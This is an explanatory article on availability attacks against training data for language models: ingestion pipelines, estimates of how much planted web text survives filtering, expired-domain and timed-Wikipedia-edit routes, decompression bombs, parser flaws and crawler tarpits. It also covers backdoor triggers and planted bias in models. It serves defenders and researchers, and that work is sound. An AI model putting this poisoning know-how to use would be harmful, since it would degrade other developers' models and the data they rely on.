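# Availability attacks on training data: how spam, malformed files, duplicates and noise degrade models, and what stops them

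## What is an availability attack on training data?

An availability attack on training data is an attempt to make a machine-learning model worse in general, or its training slower and more expensive, by putting junk into the data it learns from. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, the junk is text such as spam, garbled files, thousands of copies of one page, or strings of random characters. The attack succeeds if the model is weaker, or if an ordinary model costs the developer far more than planned. The attacker doesn't need the model to give any particular answer.

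Language models are exposed to availability attacks because their developers train them mostly on text from the open web, where anyone can publish. Poisoning, which means tampering with what a model learns from, is older than these models. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces it to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that generated signatures of computer worms. Poisoning attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

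### Availability, integrity and backdoors

In computer security, availability means that a system works when its legitimate users need it, and integrity means that nobody has tampered with what it does. NIST applies this distinction to poisoning. Availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs, while an integrity attack changes its behaviour on a few inputs that the attacker targets. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) makes a similar distinction. A backdoor is an integrity attack in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase, that the attacker planted in the training data.

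Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) give an example of an integrity attack in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained small language models on web text containing a small amount of planted material that favoured one company over a rival, in one case Citroën over Renault. Ordinary tests of a model's abilities are unlikely to reveal such a bias. Availability poisoning is easier to detect, and NIST notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal it because the damage is large. This is only partly reassuring for language models, because the developer may have spent most of the training budget by the time a test shows the damage, and a mild decline can have many causes other than an attack.

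Researchers use these terms differently. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) classifies all data poisoning as an attack on integrity. "Availability attack" also has two other common meanings. One is an attack on a model already in service. For example, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists floods of prompts and requests that run up the operator's bill. The other meaning comes from computer vision. *What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?* (2022) uses the term for invisible changes to images that stop a model from learning anything useful from them, often to protect people's photographs. From here on, the term means an attack on training data that aims to lower a model's general usefulness or stall its training.

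### From web page to training text

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its crawl for August 2026 holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Developers pass these crawls through an ingestion pipeline, a chain of programs that fetch pages, parse them, extract the text, filter it, remove duplicates, split it into tokens and mix the sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for nearly every stage. The model's web data came from 104 Common Crawl releases.

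| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from the crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After heuristic filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Fetching saves the raw page. A parser reads its HTML, and an extractor keeps the main text while dropping menus and other page elements. Heuristic filters, which are fixed rules, then remove documents that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, or contain too many symbols, too much internal repetition or stock spam phrases. A language detector keeps the English documents. Deduplication then removes identical documents, followed by near-duplicates that differ only in, for example, a header. Finally, it removes all but one copy of any repeated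 passage of 500 bytes or more.

A quality classifier, a small trained model, then scores each remaining document. The Olmo team sorted the text into 480 bins by topic and score, and used many small proxy runs to choose how much to draw from each. Low-scoring text can drop out at this point, and the best can appear up to seven times. About one web document in eighty made it from extraction to the final mix. Junk that an attacker publishes on any one ordinary page is therefore unlikely to get through, but a page that does may reach several models. Graf and colleagues found that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other widely used training sets.

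### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. During the main phase of training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss measures the error in these predictions as the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With the natural logarithm, a model that gives equal probability to each of 50,256 possible tokens has a loss of about 10.8, and one that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

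Developers measure this on text kept out of training, because a model can score well on text it has memorised. The result is called the held-out loss, and lower is better. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) used about 150 million held-out tokens.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a run uses. The standard estimate is

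C ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and T the number of training tokens. The smaller Olmo 3 model has about 7 billion parameters and its mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations. A junk token costs as much to process as a good one. If 1% of that mix were junk, the run would spend some 2.5 × 10²¹ operations on 59 billion worthless tokens.

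That 1% is the contamination share, the fraction of training tokens that are junk. The damage may not match this share, because junk may also interfere with what the model learns from the other tokens. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore ask how little compute a clean run would need to reach the same held-out loss. They use "compute-equivalent loss" to mean the fraction of the contaminated run's compute that was wasted.

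### Who attacks, and for what

The easiest role for an attacker to take is that of a website owner, who controls everything a crawler fetches from the site and can serve as many pages as the crawler will accept. Some site owners run crawler tarpits, programs that feed crawlers an endless supply of linked, generated pages.

Graf and colleagues assume the attacker is a commenter, someone who writes on other people's pages. This attacker does not know which pages a crawler will visit and never sees the training code, the data or the model, but can post automatically and run publicly released filtering tools on a text before posting it.

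Dataset contributors can reach training data more directly, because they add material to a source that developers already trust. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work by Carlini and colleagues on editing Wikipedia and buying web addresses that published datasets point to. But a small trusted source is poorly suited to degrading a model's general performance. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied 0.04% of the tokens in *Olmo 3*'s final mix. An insider with access to the developer's data stores could do much more by adding junk after the filters have run. The defences against insiders are ordinary corporate controls, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list audit logs, access control and approval workflows.

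An attacker's most obvious aim is to make the model worse. Another is to waste compute, by making a developer who notices the damage train for longer or start again to reach the quality the model would have had anyway. An attacker can also raise the cost of cleaning the data, even if no junk reaches the model, because the developer still pays to fetch, store, parse and score every page. Stricter filters also throw away good text along with the bad. Crude junk is enough to burden the cleaning process if there is a lot of it, but junk meant to weaken the model has to resemble text that the filters keep.

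### An early case: the SpamBayes mail filter

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how an outsider could make a popular mail filter useless. SpamBayes had more than 700,000 downloads. It learns from messages labelled as spam or as legitimate mail, and gives each word w a score:

score(w) = S(w) / (S(w) + L(w))

S(w) is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and L(w) is the same share for legitimate messages. A score near 1 means the word is typical of spam. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words in a new message into a single number between 0 and 1. The message counts as legitimate if this number is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" otherwise.

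The Berkeley team assumed the attacker could send mail that the victim would later use to retrain the filter. They also limited the attacker, who could write the body of a message but not its headers, and whose messages would all be correctly labeled as spam. The attack messages were long lists of ordinary words, taken either from an English dictionary of 98,568 words or from the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts. After training on these messages, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam.

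The formula shows why so few messages were enough. If a training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, a word that occurs in ten legitimate messages and one spam message has a score of about 0.09. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to about 0.91. The same attack raises the score of a common word, found in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, only from 0.09 to 0.23. The damage comes from the many less common words that any real message contains.

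In the experiments, 101 attack messages based on the Usenet list, 1% of a training set of 10,000, caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The filter marked some of that mail "unsure" rather than "spam", but a user who has to search a second folder for real mail has little reason to keep the filter.

The 1% figure counts messages, and the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues report that in the Usenet version, 204 attack messages, or 2% of the messages, held about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original training set. Half as many messages would hold about 3.2 times as many, so junk made up roughly three quarters of all tokens at the point where the filter failed. SpamBayes counts how many messages contain a word, so the number of messages matters to it, whereas a language model's loss averages over tokens. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence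 that 1% of junk text would ruin a language model, though it is good evidence that an outsider can ruin a learning system through its training data.

The same team proposed a defence called "reject on negative impact", or RONI, which tests how each incoming message affects the filter's accuracy. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from an initial pool of mail, then trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new message. The defender compares how many validation messages each filter classifies correctly, averages the difference over five trials, and rejects the message if the average drop is too large. Every dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every attack message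 in the test and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

RONI failed against a narrower attack meant to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. Nelson and colleagues class this as a targeted availability attack, though by the definitions above it is closer to an integrity attack. The defender does not yet have the email the attack is meant to block, so tests on the validation set do not reveal the harm. RONI's approach is sound against general degradation, but it requires ten small training runs per message, which is impractical for billions of documents. Developers can still run the comparison on whole sources. The *Olmo 3* team tested candidate datasets for a later training phase by training briefly on 5 billion tokens of the candidate plus 5 billion of web text, and comparing the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Testing a whole source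 at once could miss a small amount of junk in a large, otherwise good source.

### What accidental junk can and cannot show

Few researchers have attacked a large training run on purpose, so much of the evidence on harm comes from junk that nobody planted. The link between the two is a simple model of a dirty training set:

P(mixed) = a × P(junk) + (1 − a) × P(clean)

Here a is the contamination share, and each P is a probability distribution over text. A sample from the mixed set is junk with probability a and clean text otherwise. Statisticians call this the Huber contamination model. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) use it in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* to study gibberish at shares of 1%, 5% and 20%.

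Because loss is an average, it splits in the same way. A model's loss on the mixed set is a times its loss on junk plus (1 − a) times its loss on clean text. Training lowers the sum, but the developer cares only about the clean part. Junk can therefore do harm by displacement, since a run of fixed length T includes only (1 − a) × T clean tokens, and by interference, if fitting the junk makes the model fit clean text worse. The formula doesn't account for how often each document repeats. A thousand different junk pages and one page copied a thousand times can have the same a, but Chudnovsky and colleagues find that they do different amounts of damage.

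The formula also has no term for motive. Ru and colleagues point out that web crawls pick up gibberish from decoding errors, anti-crawling measures and abandoned sites. A model trained on a garbled page adjusts its parameters in the same way whether the garbling was accidental or deliberate. If an experiment measures how a given share of one kind of junk affects held-out loss, the result should also hold for an attacker who plants the same share of that junk.

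The trouble is that an attacker gets to choose the junk. Someone with enough knowledge of the model could even optimise it for damage, which no accident does. And the share that counts is the share after filtering. If junk makes up a fraction w of crawled documents, and the pipeline keeps a fraction s of the junk and c of the clean text, then the junk share of the surviving documents is

w × s / (w × s + (1 − w) × c)

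If 10% of a crawl is junk, and a pipeline keeps 4% of the clean documents and 1% of the junk, about 2.7% of the remaining documents are junk. If an attacker finds junk that survives as often as clean text, that share rises to 10%. Accidental junk isn't designed to pass filters, so its survival rate probably understates that of deliberate junk. Nelson and colleagues noted in 2008 that an attacker could adjust messages to get past checks on size or wording. Generated nonsense can pass a filter even without being tuned against it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that the released FineWeb training set contains a page of tarpit output, which the language filter had scored as English with a confidence of 0.985.

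## How much planted text gets into a training set?

The tarpit page in FineWeb proves that planted text can reach a released training set, but not how often it does. The useful figure for defenders is the inclusion probability, the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in the finished training set.

As a baseline for ordinary pages, about one in eighty of the documents extracted from Common Crawl for *Olmo 3* reached the final mix. That figure understates a page's chances, because many of the duplicates came from repeated crawls of the same website. A page that appears unchanged in ten crawls counts as ten documents before deduplication and one after. The first filters passed 15.4% of documents, and 32.6% of the cleaned pool reached the mix, so without deduplication a page's chance would be about 5%.

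### The odds for a planted comment

Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for an attacker who posts comments on other people's pages. Their method, HALFLIFE, splits it into three factors:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text captured) × P(not filtered)

Each factor applies only to the pages that got through the one before, so the three can be multiplied.

For the first factor, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with their own short questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the text extractor used for Olmo 3, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. For the third, they applied Olmo 3's filters in order. The table follows a million crawled pages through these steps.

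| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extractor keeps the planted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Heuristic filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the inclusion probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% (roughly one page in 750).

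Graf and colleagues also ran a deduplication filter, which removed nothing further, whereas deduplication removed three quarters of the documents in Olmo 3. This is probably because pages sampled from a single crawl include few duplicates, while Olmo 3 combined 104 crawls. A larger collection would hold older copies of many of the pages, but deduplicating it would not necessarily remove the planted text. Olmo 3's pipeline keeps the most recent page in each group of near-duplicates, which is the version most likely to include a new comment.

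Whether a planted comment survives filtering depends mostly on the page around it. The filters score whole documents, and 37 words change a typical page very little. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones, so defenders can't expect page-level filters to catch planted comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1, revise planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but survival did not rise significantly. They suggest that developers remove comment sections or filter them separately, and treat text that appears between two crawls of the same page as riskier.

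### How firm is the 0.13%?

The first factor is probably too high, because a page can display comments without accepting them from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, had forms that took posts without an account. An attacker limited to those forms would have an inclusion probability of about 0.03%.

The team also simulated the injection. To avoid harming real sites, they posted comments only on their own test installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the comment pages they counted. On live sites, spam filters and moderators would remove some comments before a crawler arrived. Because the sample came from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, the estimate also doesn't account for the chance that the crawler never visits the page.

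The filtering factor could be wrong in either direction, since it comes from one developer's pipeline. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl responses through reproductions of three public pipelines. C4's kept 15.3%, FineWeb's kept 8.7% and DCLM's kept 0.2%. The differences are large, though the DCLM figure is rough because it rests on about four pages. For another training set, the inclusion probability could be a few times higher than 0.13% or many times lower.

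One small check compared such a reproduction with the real training set. The reproduced FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived pages from one tarpit. Two crawls had captured 36 of those pages, and the researchers found one of the 36 (2.8%) in the FineWeb data released for those crawls. One page is too few to confirm the rate, but it shows that tarpit text did get into the real dataset. Outsiders can't run this check on a closed model, because AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or store.

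### Why adverts fail

Graf and colleagues found that advert text almost never reaches a crawler's saved copy of a page, even though anyone can buy space on other people's pages through an advertising network. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl, and none contained a text advert. About 93% of the slots were empty containers that a script fills only when a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

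Some crawlers run scripts, so the team reloaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% put text on the page, but it was Google's automatic topic links or stray code, never an advertiser's words. The study left out sponsored articles and other adverts that the site owner places directly. A crawler could well capture those, but an attacker would have to arrange them site by site.

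### What happens when a model rewrites the pages

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training to get cleaner prose. The Olmo 3 team used rewritten text in a later training phase, including 5.6 billion tokens of rewritten maths pages. The chance that planted text survives rephrasing is therefore a fourth factor in the inclusion probability, and it depends heavily on the kind of text.

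Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text, each in more than 250 pages that had already passed every filter. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then paraphrased the pages one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, strings of random characters in 1.2%, and instructions repeated word for word in 1.0%. The fourth kind paired a harmful answer with a trigger phrase. The answer survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%.

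In the test for random characters, a document counted only if it still contained both the gibberish and a trigger phrase planted with it, so the survival rate for gibberish alone may be higher than 1.2%. Even so, a paraphrasing model can easily restate a false claim but has no sensible way to restate random characters.

Rewriting lowers the inclusion probability for a fluent claim from 0.13% to about 0.085%, and for gibberish to about 0.0016%. It is therefore a strong defence against crude junk but a weak one against junk that reads well. It also requires running every page through a language model, in addition to the ordinary filters.

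### From pages to tokens

Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as a target for the attacker, because earlier experiments found that this many were enough to plant a backdoor. The number of pages the attacker must try is the target divided by the inclusion probability:

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker can skip them and post on the remaining 6,500 or so. An attacker who uses only forms that need no account has to search more than 800,000 pages to find enough of them. Both numbers are small compared with the 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 release, and an attacker could automate the posting.

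An attack that relies on volume is a different matter, because what counts there is the share of training tokens. Consider an extreme case in which the attacker plants one comment on every page with comments in every crawl, and no moderator removes any of them. The result looks very different depending on what it is a share of:

| Measured as a share of | Planted text that reaches the training set |
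|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 0.13% carry a comment that gets in |
| Kept web documents | about 2.4% contain a comment |
| Kept web tokens | about 0.15% belong to a comment |

The share of kept documents is much larger than 0.13% because the filters remove most other pages too. They kept 5.5% of comment pages, close to the 5% kept for ordinary Olmo 3 documents without deduplication. If the two rates were equal, they would cancel out and the share would be 3.4% × 71.9%, or 2.4%.

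The share of tokens is smaller still because a comment is only part of a page. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, at the usual ratio of about four tokens to three words. Olmo 3's pool of cleaned web text holds 8.14 trillion tokens in 9.67 billion documents, an average of about 840 tokens each. The comment is therefore about 6% of an average document, and 6% of 2.4% is about 0.15%. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens in Olmo 3's final mix, so the comments would make up about 0.11% of that mix.

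Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13%, which is a share of crawled pages, with Wikipedia's 0.067%, which is a share of the documents kept in Olmo 3's pool. Counted the same way, comments on every available page would outnumber Wikipedia's articles by about 36 to 1 in documents, and by less than 3 to 1 in tokens.

A more realistic campaign falls far short of this ceiling. The 250 comments that survive from 190,000 attempted pages total 12,500 tokens, or about two billionths of Olmo 3's mix. To supply 1% of the mix, an attacker would need about 1.2 billion surviving comments, which would mean attempting 900 billion pages, more than three times the number of documents the Olmo 3 team extracted from all 104 crawls. Posting longer comments, or several per page, would reduce the number of pages needed, but it would also change each page enough that the survival rates above might not hold, and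 site owners would be more likely to notice.

Graf and colleagues trained models on data in which planted opinions made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. By the same arithmetic, 0.1% is almost the most that commenters could reach in Olmo 3's training mix, since it would take a planted comment on nearly every page that has comments. Even 0.001% of a mix that size would require attempts on about 900 million pages. The experiments show that such shares can sway small models, but the inclusion estimate suggests that commenters would struggle to reach them in a large model's training data.

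Comments therefore suit an attack that needs only a few documents. An attacker who wants to dilute the training set does better with their own pages, which they can fill entirely with junk. But those pages have no good text to help them pass the filters. Even if they passed as often as ordinary pages and were as long, the attacker would need 1% of the crawl to supply 1% of the web tokens. In a crawl the size of October's, that is 21.6 million pages, or about as many as 400,000 websites would contribute at the August crawl's average of 53 pages per host. If a developer combined years of crawls, one month's junk would be a smaller share of the data, so the attacker would have to sustain the effort.

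### Expired domains

Two older routes don't require an attacker to guess which pages a crawler will visit. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured both in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). The first exploits datasets distributed as lists of image addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the images separately. When a listed domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and choose what later users receive.

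The team found that an attacker could gain control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for no more than $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%. To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six lapsed domains for each and logged the requests for a year. They counted at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month. They served no harmful images and found no evidence that anyone else had used the method.

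These shares are large enough for a targeted attack but far too small to make a model worse by sheer volume. In a local test, 1,000 altered images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

Six of the datasets now include cryptographic hashes, which change if even one byte of an image changes. Anyone downloading the images can use the hashes to reject altered ones, but this also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals.

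Text sets built from Common Crawl are less exposed, because the archive stores the pages themselves and someone who later buys a domain can't change the old copies. The new owner can still publish new pages under the established name for future crawls to collect. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that, according to the security firm Infoblox, buyers re-registered about 65,000 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026. The buyers it describes wanted the old sites' visitors and search ranking, often for malware scams.

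### Timed Wikipedia edits

The other route exploits Wikipedia's dumps, the periodic copies of its articles that it publishes for people who want the text in bulk. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but if Wikipedia copies an article into a dump before they do, the vandalism stays in that dump permanently.

Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict, to within about half an hour, when a Wikipedia dump would copy most articles. A malicious edit fails if it comes after the copy or if editors revert it before then. In 18 months of edit records, about a third of reversions took more than an hour. From these timings, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the dump's copies of 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. The attacker doesn't have to buy a domain and mainly needs time and accounts.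 The team made no edits, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Even if an attacker replaced all the text in 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, the junk would make up less than 0.003% of the tokens in Olmo 3's mix. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, so later edits can't affect it.

Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, has since changed the process. It stopped its mid-month dumps in January 2026 and now publishes once a month, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, its engineers' task tracker. It also introduced a new set of exports drawn from a table of current page versions that its systems update daily, according to another Phabricator entry. The old process still produces the standard file of current articles, which some users'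 tools depend on.

A monthly schedule gives vandals fewer chances, but it doesn't hold back recent edits until someone has checked them. Carlini and colleagues had proposed holding edits back, and estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%.

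## What can malformed files and endless pages do to the ingestion system?

Malformed files and endless pages can crash the ingestion pipeline, slow it down or make it lose good pages. Unlike planted text, they don't have to get through the pipeline to do harm. Site owners do run tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless pages, but nobody has publicly documented a case in which malformed files stopped or spoiled the training of a language model. The evidence for these harms comes from flaws that security researchers found in common software and from accidental losses in ordinary web data.

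### Files that expand

Web servers often compress pages, and crawlers unpack them. Compression replaces repeated data with short instructions for recreating it, so a small file can unpack into an enormous one. Security researchers call such a file a decompression bomb. DEFLATE, the compression method used in most zip files and much web traffic, can expand data to at most 1,032 times its compressed size.

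Older zip bombs got past that ceiling by nesting archives inside archives. The best-known one is 42 kilobytes and unpacks to 4.5 petabytes if a program opens all six layers, but most programs open only the first. Fifield showed in *A better zip bomb* (2019) that a single layer is enough. One of his files expands from 42 kilobytes to 5.5 gigabytes, and another from 10 megabytes to 281 terabytes, a ratio of 28 million to one. His method depends on features of the zip format, so it doesn't carry over directly to compressed web pages.

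OSV's *CVE-2025-66471* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in urllib3, a Python library for fetching web pages. A program can ask urllib3 for a page in small chunks to save memory, but from version 1.0 until the fix in 2.6.0, the library could unpack far more than the requested chunk in one step. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-66471* lists high processor use and massive memory allocation as the effects. The flaw has a severity score of 8.9 out of 10. Common Crawl's crawler runs on different software, so the risk falls mainly on developers who fetch pages themselves.

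### Parsers that stall

Some small files take a lot of memory or time to process. A page can nest elements thousands of levels deep, and a parser that calls itself for each level may run out of memory. Many heuristic filters use search patterns called regular expressions, and some programs test every possible way of matching a pattern to the text. With a badly written pattern, the number of ways can double with each extra character. Forty characters then give 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possibilities. At 100 million a second, a processor would take about three hours to check one short line.

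Milder slowdowns add up too. *SlowFuzz* (2017), a study of a tool that searches automatically for slow inputs, found files that took the bzip2 program about 300 times as long to decompress as normal. Each still took only about a fifth of a second. But if a fraction p of files take s times as long as the rest, the total processing time grows by a factor of

1 + p × (s − 1)

With 1% of files slowed 300 times, the whole job takes about four times as long.

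If a page declares the wrong text encoding, the table that maps bytes to characters, "é" can turn into "Ã©". A strict decoder stops at the first invalid byte, while a lenient one inserts a replacement symbol and continues. English letters have the same codes in most common encodings, so these errors mainly affect other languages.

### Files that run code

The most dangerous files make the computer run an attacker's code. Python's pickle format is the classic example. To load a pickle file, the computer rebuilds saved objects by following instructions in the file, and those instructions can call almost any function.

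In November 2025 a flaw affected pdfminer.six, a tool that extracts text from PDFs. A malicious PDF could make the tool load a pickle file of the attacker's choice, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-64512*, the official US record of the flaw. The attacker also had to place that file somewhere the tool could read it. The maintainers released a fix, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-70559* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that the fix was incomplete and that versions before 30 December 2025 remained vulnerable.

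Software that reads a data-only format can also be unsafe. Parquet is a common format for large datasets. Wu (2025), in *CVE-2025-30065*, announced that one module of its Java software, up to version 1.15.0, could run an attacker's code while reading a file's schema, the description of its columns. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, which is based on a system that accepts files from the internet and processes them with high privileges, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-30065* (2025). An assessment listed in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-30065* (2025) recorded no exploitation.

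A malicious Parquet file is more likely to come from someone who contributes a ready-made dataset than from an ordinary web page, because crawlers collect mostly HTML. If the attacker's code runs, they have an insider's access and may be able to delete good data.

### Crashes and retries

A crash is at least visible, because the worker (the process handling a batch of files) stops and reports an error. The pipeline usually then retries the batch. This helps if a network fault caused the crash, but a malformed file will crash the worker every time.

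When a malformed file makes a task fail, the amount of work lost depends on the size of the task. DataTrove, a library for processing training text, restarts a failed task from the beginning, so its documentation recommends many small tasks over a few large ones. If the operator gives up on a task that keeps failing, the good files in it are lost too.

Crawl archives make this risk larger, because each archive file holds many pages. The March 2025 crawl stored 2.74 billion pages in 100,000 files, as Vaughan (2025), in *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, reports, which is about 27,400 pages per file. Suppose that one page in 100,000 crashes the parser, and that these pages are scattered at random. The share of archive files with at least one such page is

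1 − (1 − 0.00001)^27,400 ≈ 24%

If 0.001% of the pages in a crawl are bad, a pipeline that drops every archive file containing one can lose almost a quarter of the crawl, instead of only the bad pages. An attacker would need a flaw that reliably crashes the developer's parser to cause this loss, but a pipeline should still never discard a whole batch because of one record.

### Losses that nobody notices

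Many pipelines avoid crashes by skipping whatever they can't read. For example, NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data skips a page when the extractor returns nothing for it, according to NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.common_crawl.extract*. Unless someone counts the skipped pages, the developer can't tell whether the pipeline skipped a few broken files or a whole category of text.

Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured a large accidental loss of this kind. Until March 2025, Common Crawl kept only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of each file. Foppiano studied 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl for which complete copies also existed. The limit had cut short only 23% of the PDFs, but these were the longest and held 63% of the text.

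A truncated PDF is usually unreadable. Foppiano ran two common PDF programs on 1.2 million truncated files. PyMuPDF opened 98.9% of them but found no text in 72.4%, so a pipeline that checks only whether files open would miss these failures. PDFium failed to open 96.7%, but those failures produced errors. PyMuPDF recovered 11.4% of the text and PDFium 1.4%.

These losses change what kind of text remains. Large PDFs should supply 63% of the words in the collection. After extraction with PyMuPDF, they supply about

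(63.1 × 0.114) / (36.9 + 63.1 × 0.114) ≈ 16%

With PDFium, the figure is about 2%. The resulting training data would contain far fewer long reports. Documents typeset with TeX, a system popular with mathematicians and scientists, would probably be affected more than most, since they make up 1.7% of the PDFs but 4.1% of the text.

Ingestion can also silently lose ordinary web pages. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three text extractors on the same pages, then applied the same filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. The losses also clustered by website. On 26.7% of the domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of those pages.

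The choice of extractor barely affected performance on a broad set of language tests, where models with 7 billion parameters scored between 41.2 and 42.6. Li and colleagues then trained models on a mix in which a fifth of the data came from pages with tables. On questions about tables, the model scored 11.9 with the best extractor but only 1.6 with jusText, which usually deletes tables. A model trained without those pages scored 1.1. A developer who looked only at the general score would not have known that the tables were missing.

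Both studies concern accidents. To get the same effect, an attacker would have to make a pipeline skip other people's pages, which is hard from outside unless one bad record also makes the pipeline lose the records near it. Keeping the crawler busy is a more practical way to exclude good pages.

### Endless pages and the crawl budget

A crawler can fetch only a limited number of pages in each crawl, a limit called its budget. A site that generates a new page for every link can offer more pages than this budget allows, and each one the crawler fetches takes the place of a page from another site.

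Polite crawlers wait between requests, which gives some protection. At one page a second, a crawler would collect about 1.2 million pages from an endless site during the 14 days of the March crawl, or 0.04% of the total. But an attacker can spread the site over many hosts. A thousand hosts would take up 44% of the crawl, and they could all be under one domain name, which costs a few dollars.

In *IRLbot*, a thesis on a crawler built for billions of pages, Lee (2008) found that fixed speed limits per host could not cope with spam sites that branch into huge numbers of links. Breadth-first crawling, which visits pages in the order they are discovered, also failed because such sites soon fill the queue. IRLbot instead gave each domain a page budget based on its apparent reputation, as *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls* describes. With a budget of 10,000 pages per domain,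 the thousand hosts above would get 10,000 pages in total. An attacker with a thousand separate domains could still get 10 million pages, but that is only 0.4% of the crawl.

A low budget for every domain would also shut out large, useful sites, so crawlers need a way to decide which ones deserve more. Common Crawl ranks hosts by harmonic centrality, which it said in 2017 was less open to influence from spam. The score of a host x is

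H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

where the sum runs over every other host y from which links lead to x, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get there. If 100 million hosts can each reach x in four links, they add 25 million to its score. A thousand trap hosts that all link to one another add only 999 to each other's scores.

The measure has a weakness, however. If x links to a trap, the same 100 million hosts can reach the trap in five links, which gives the trap a score of at least 20 million. One link from a well-connected site therefore raises the score far more than a thousand links from unknown sites. This makes expired domains attractive, because old links may still point to them.

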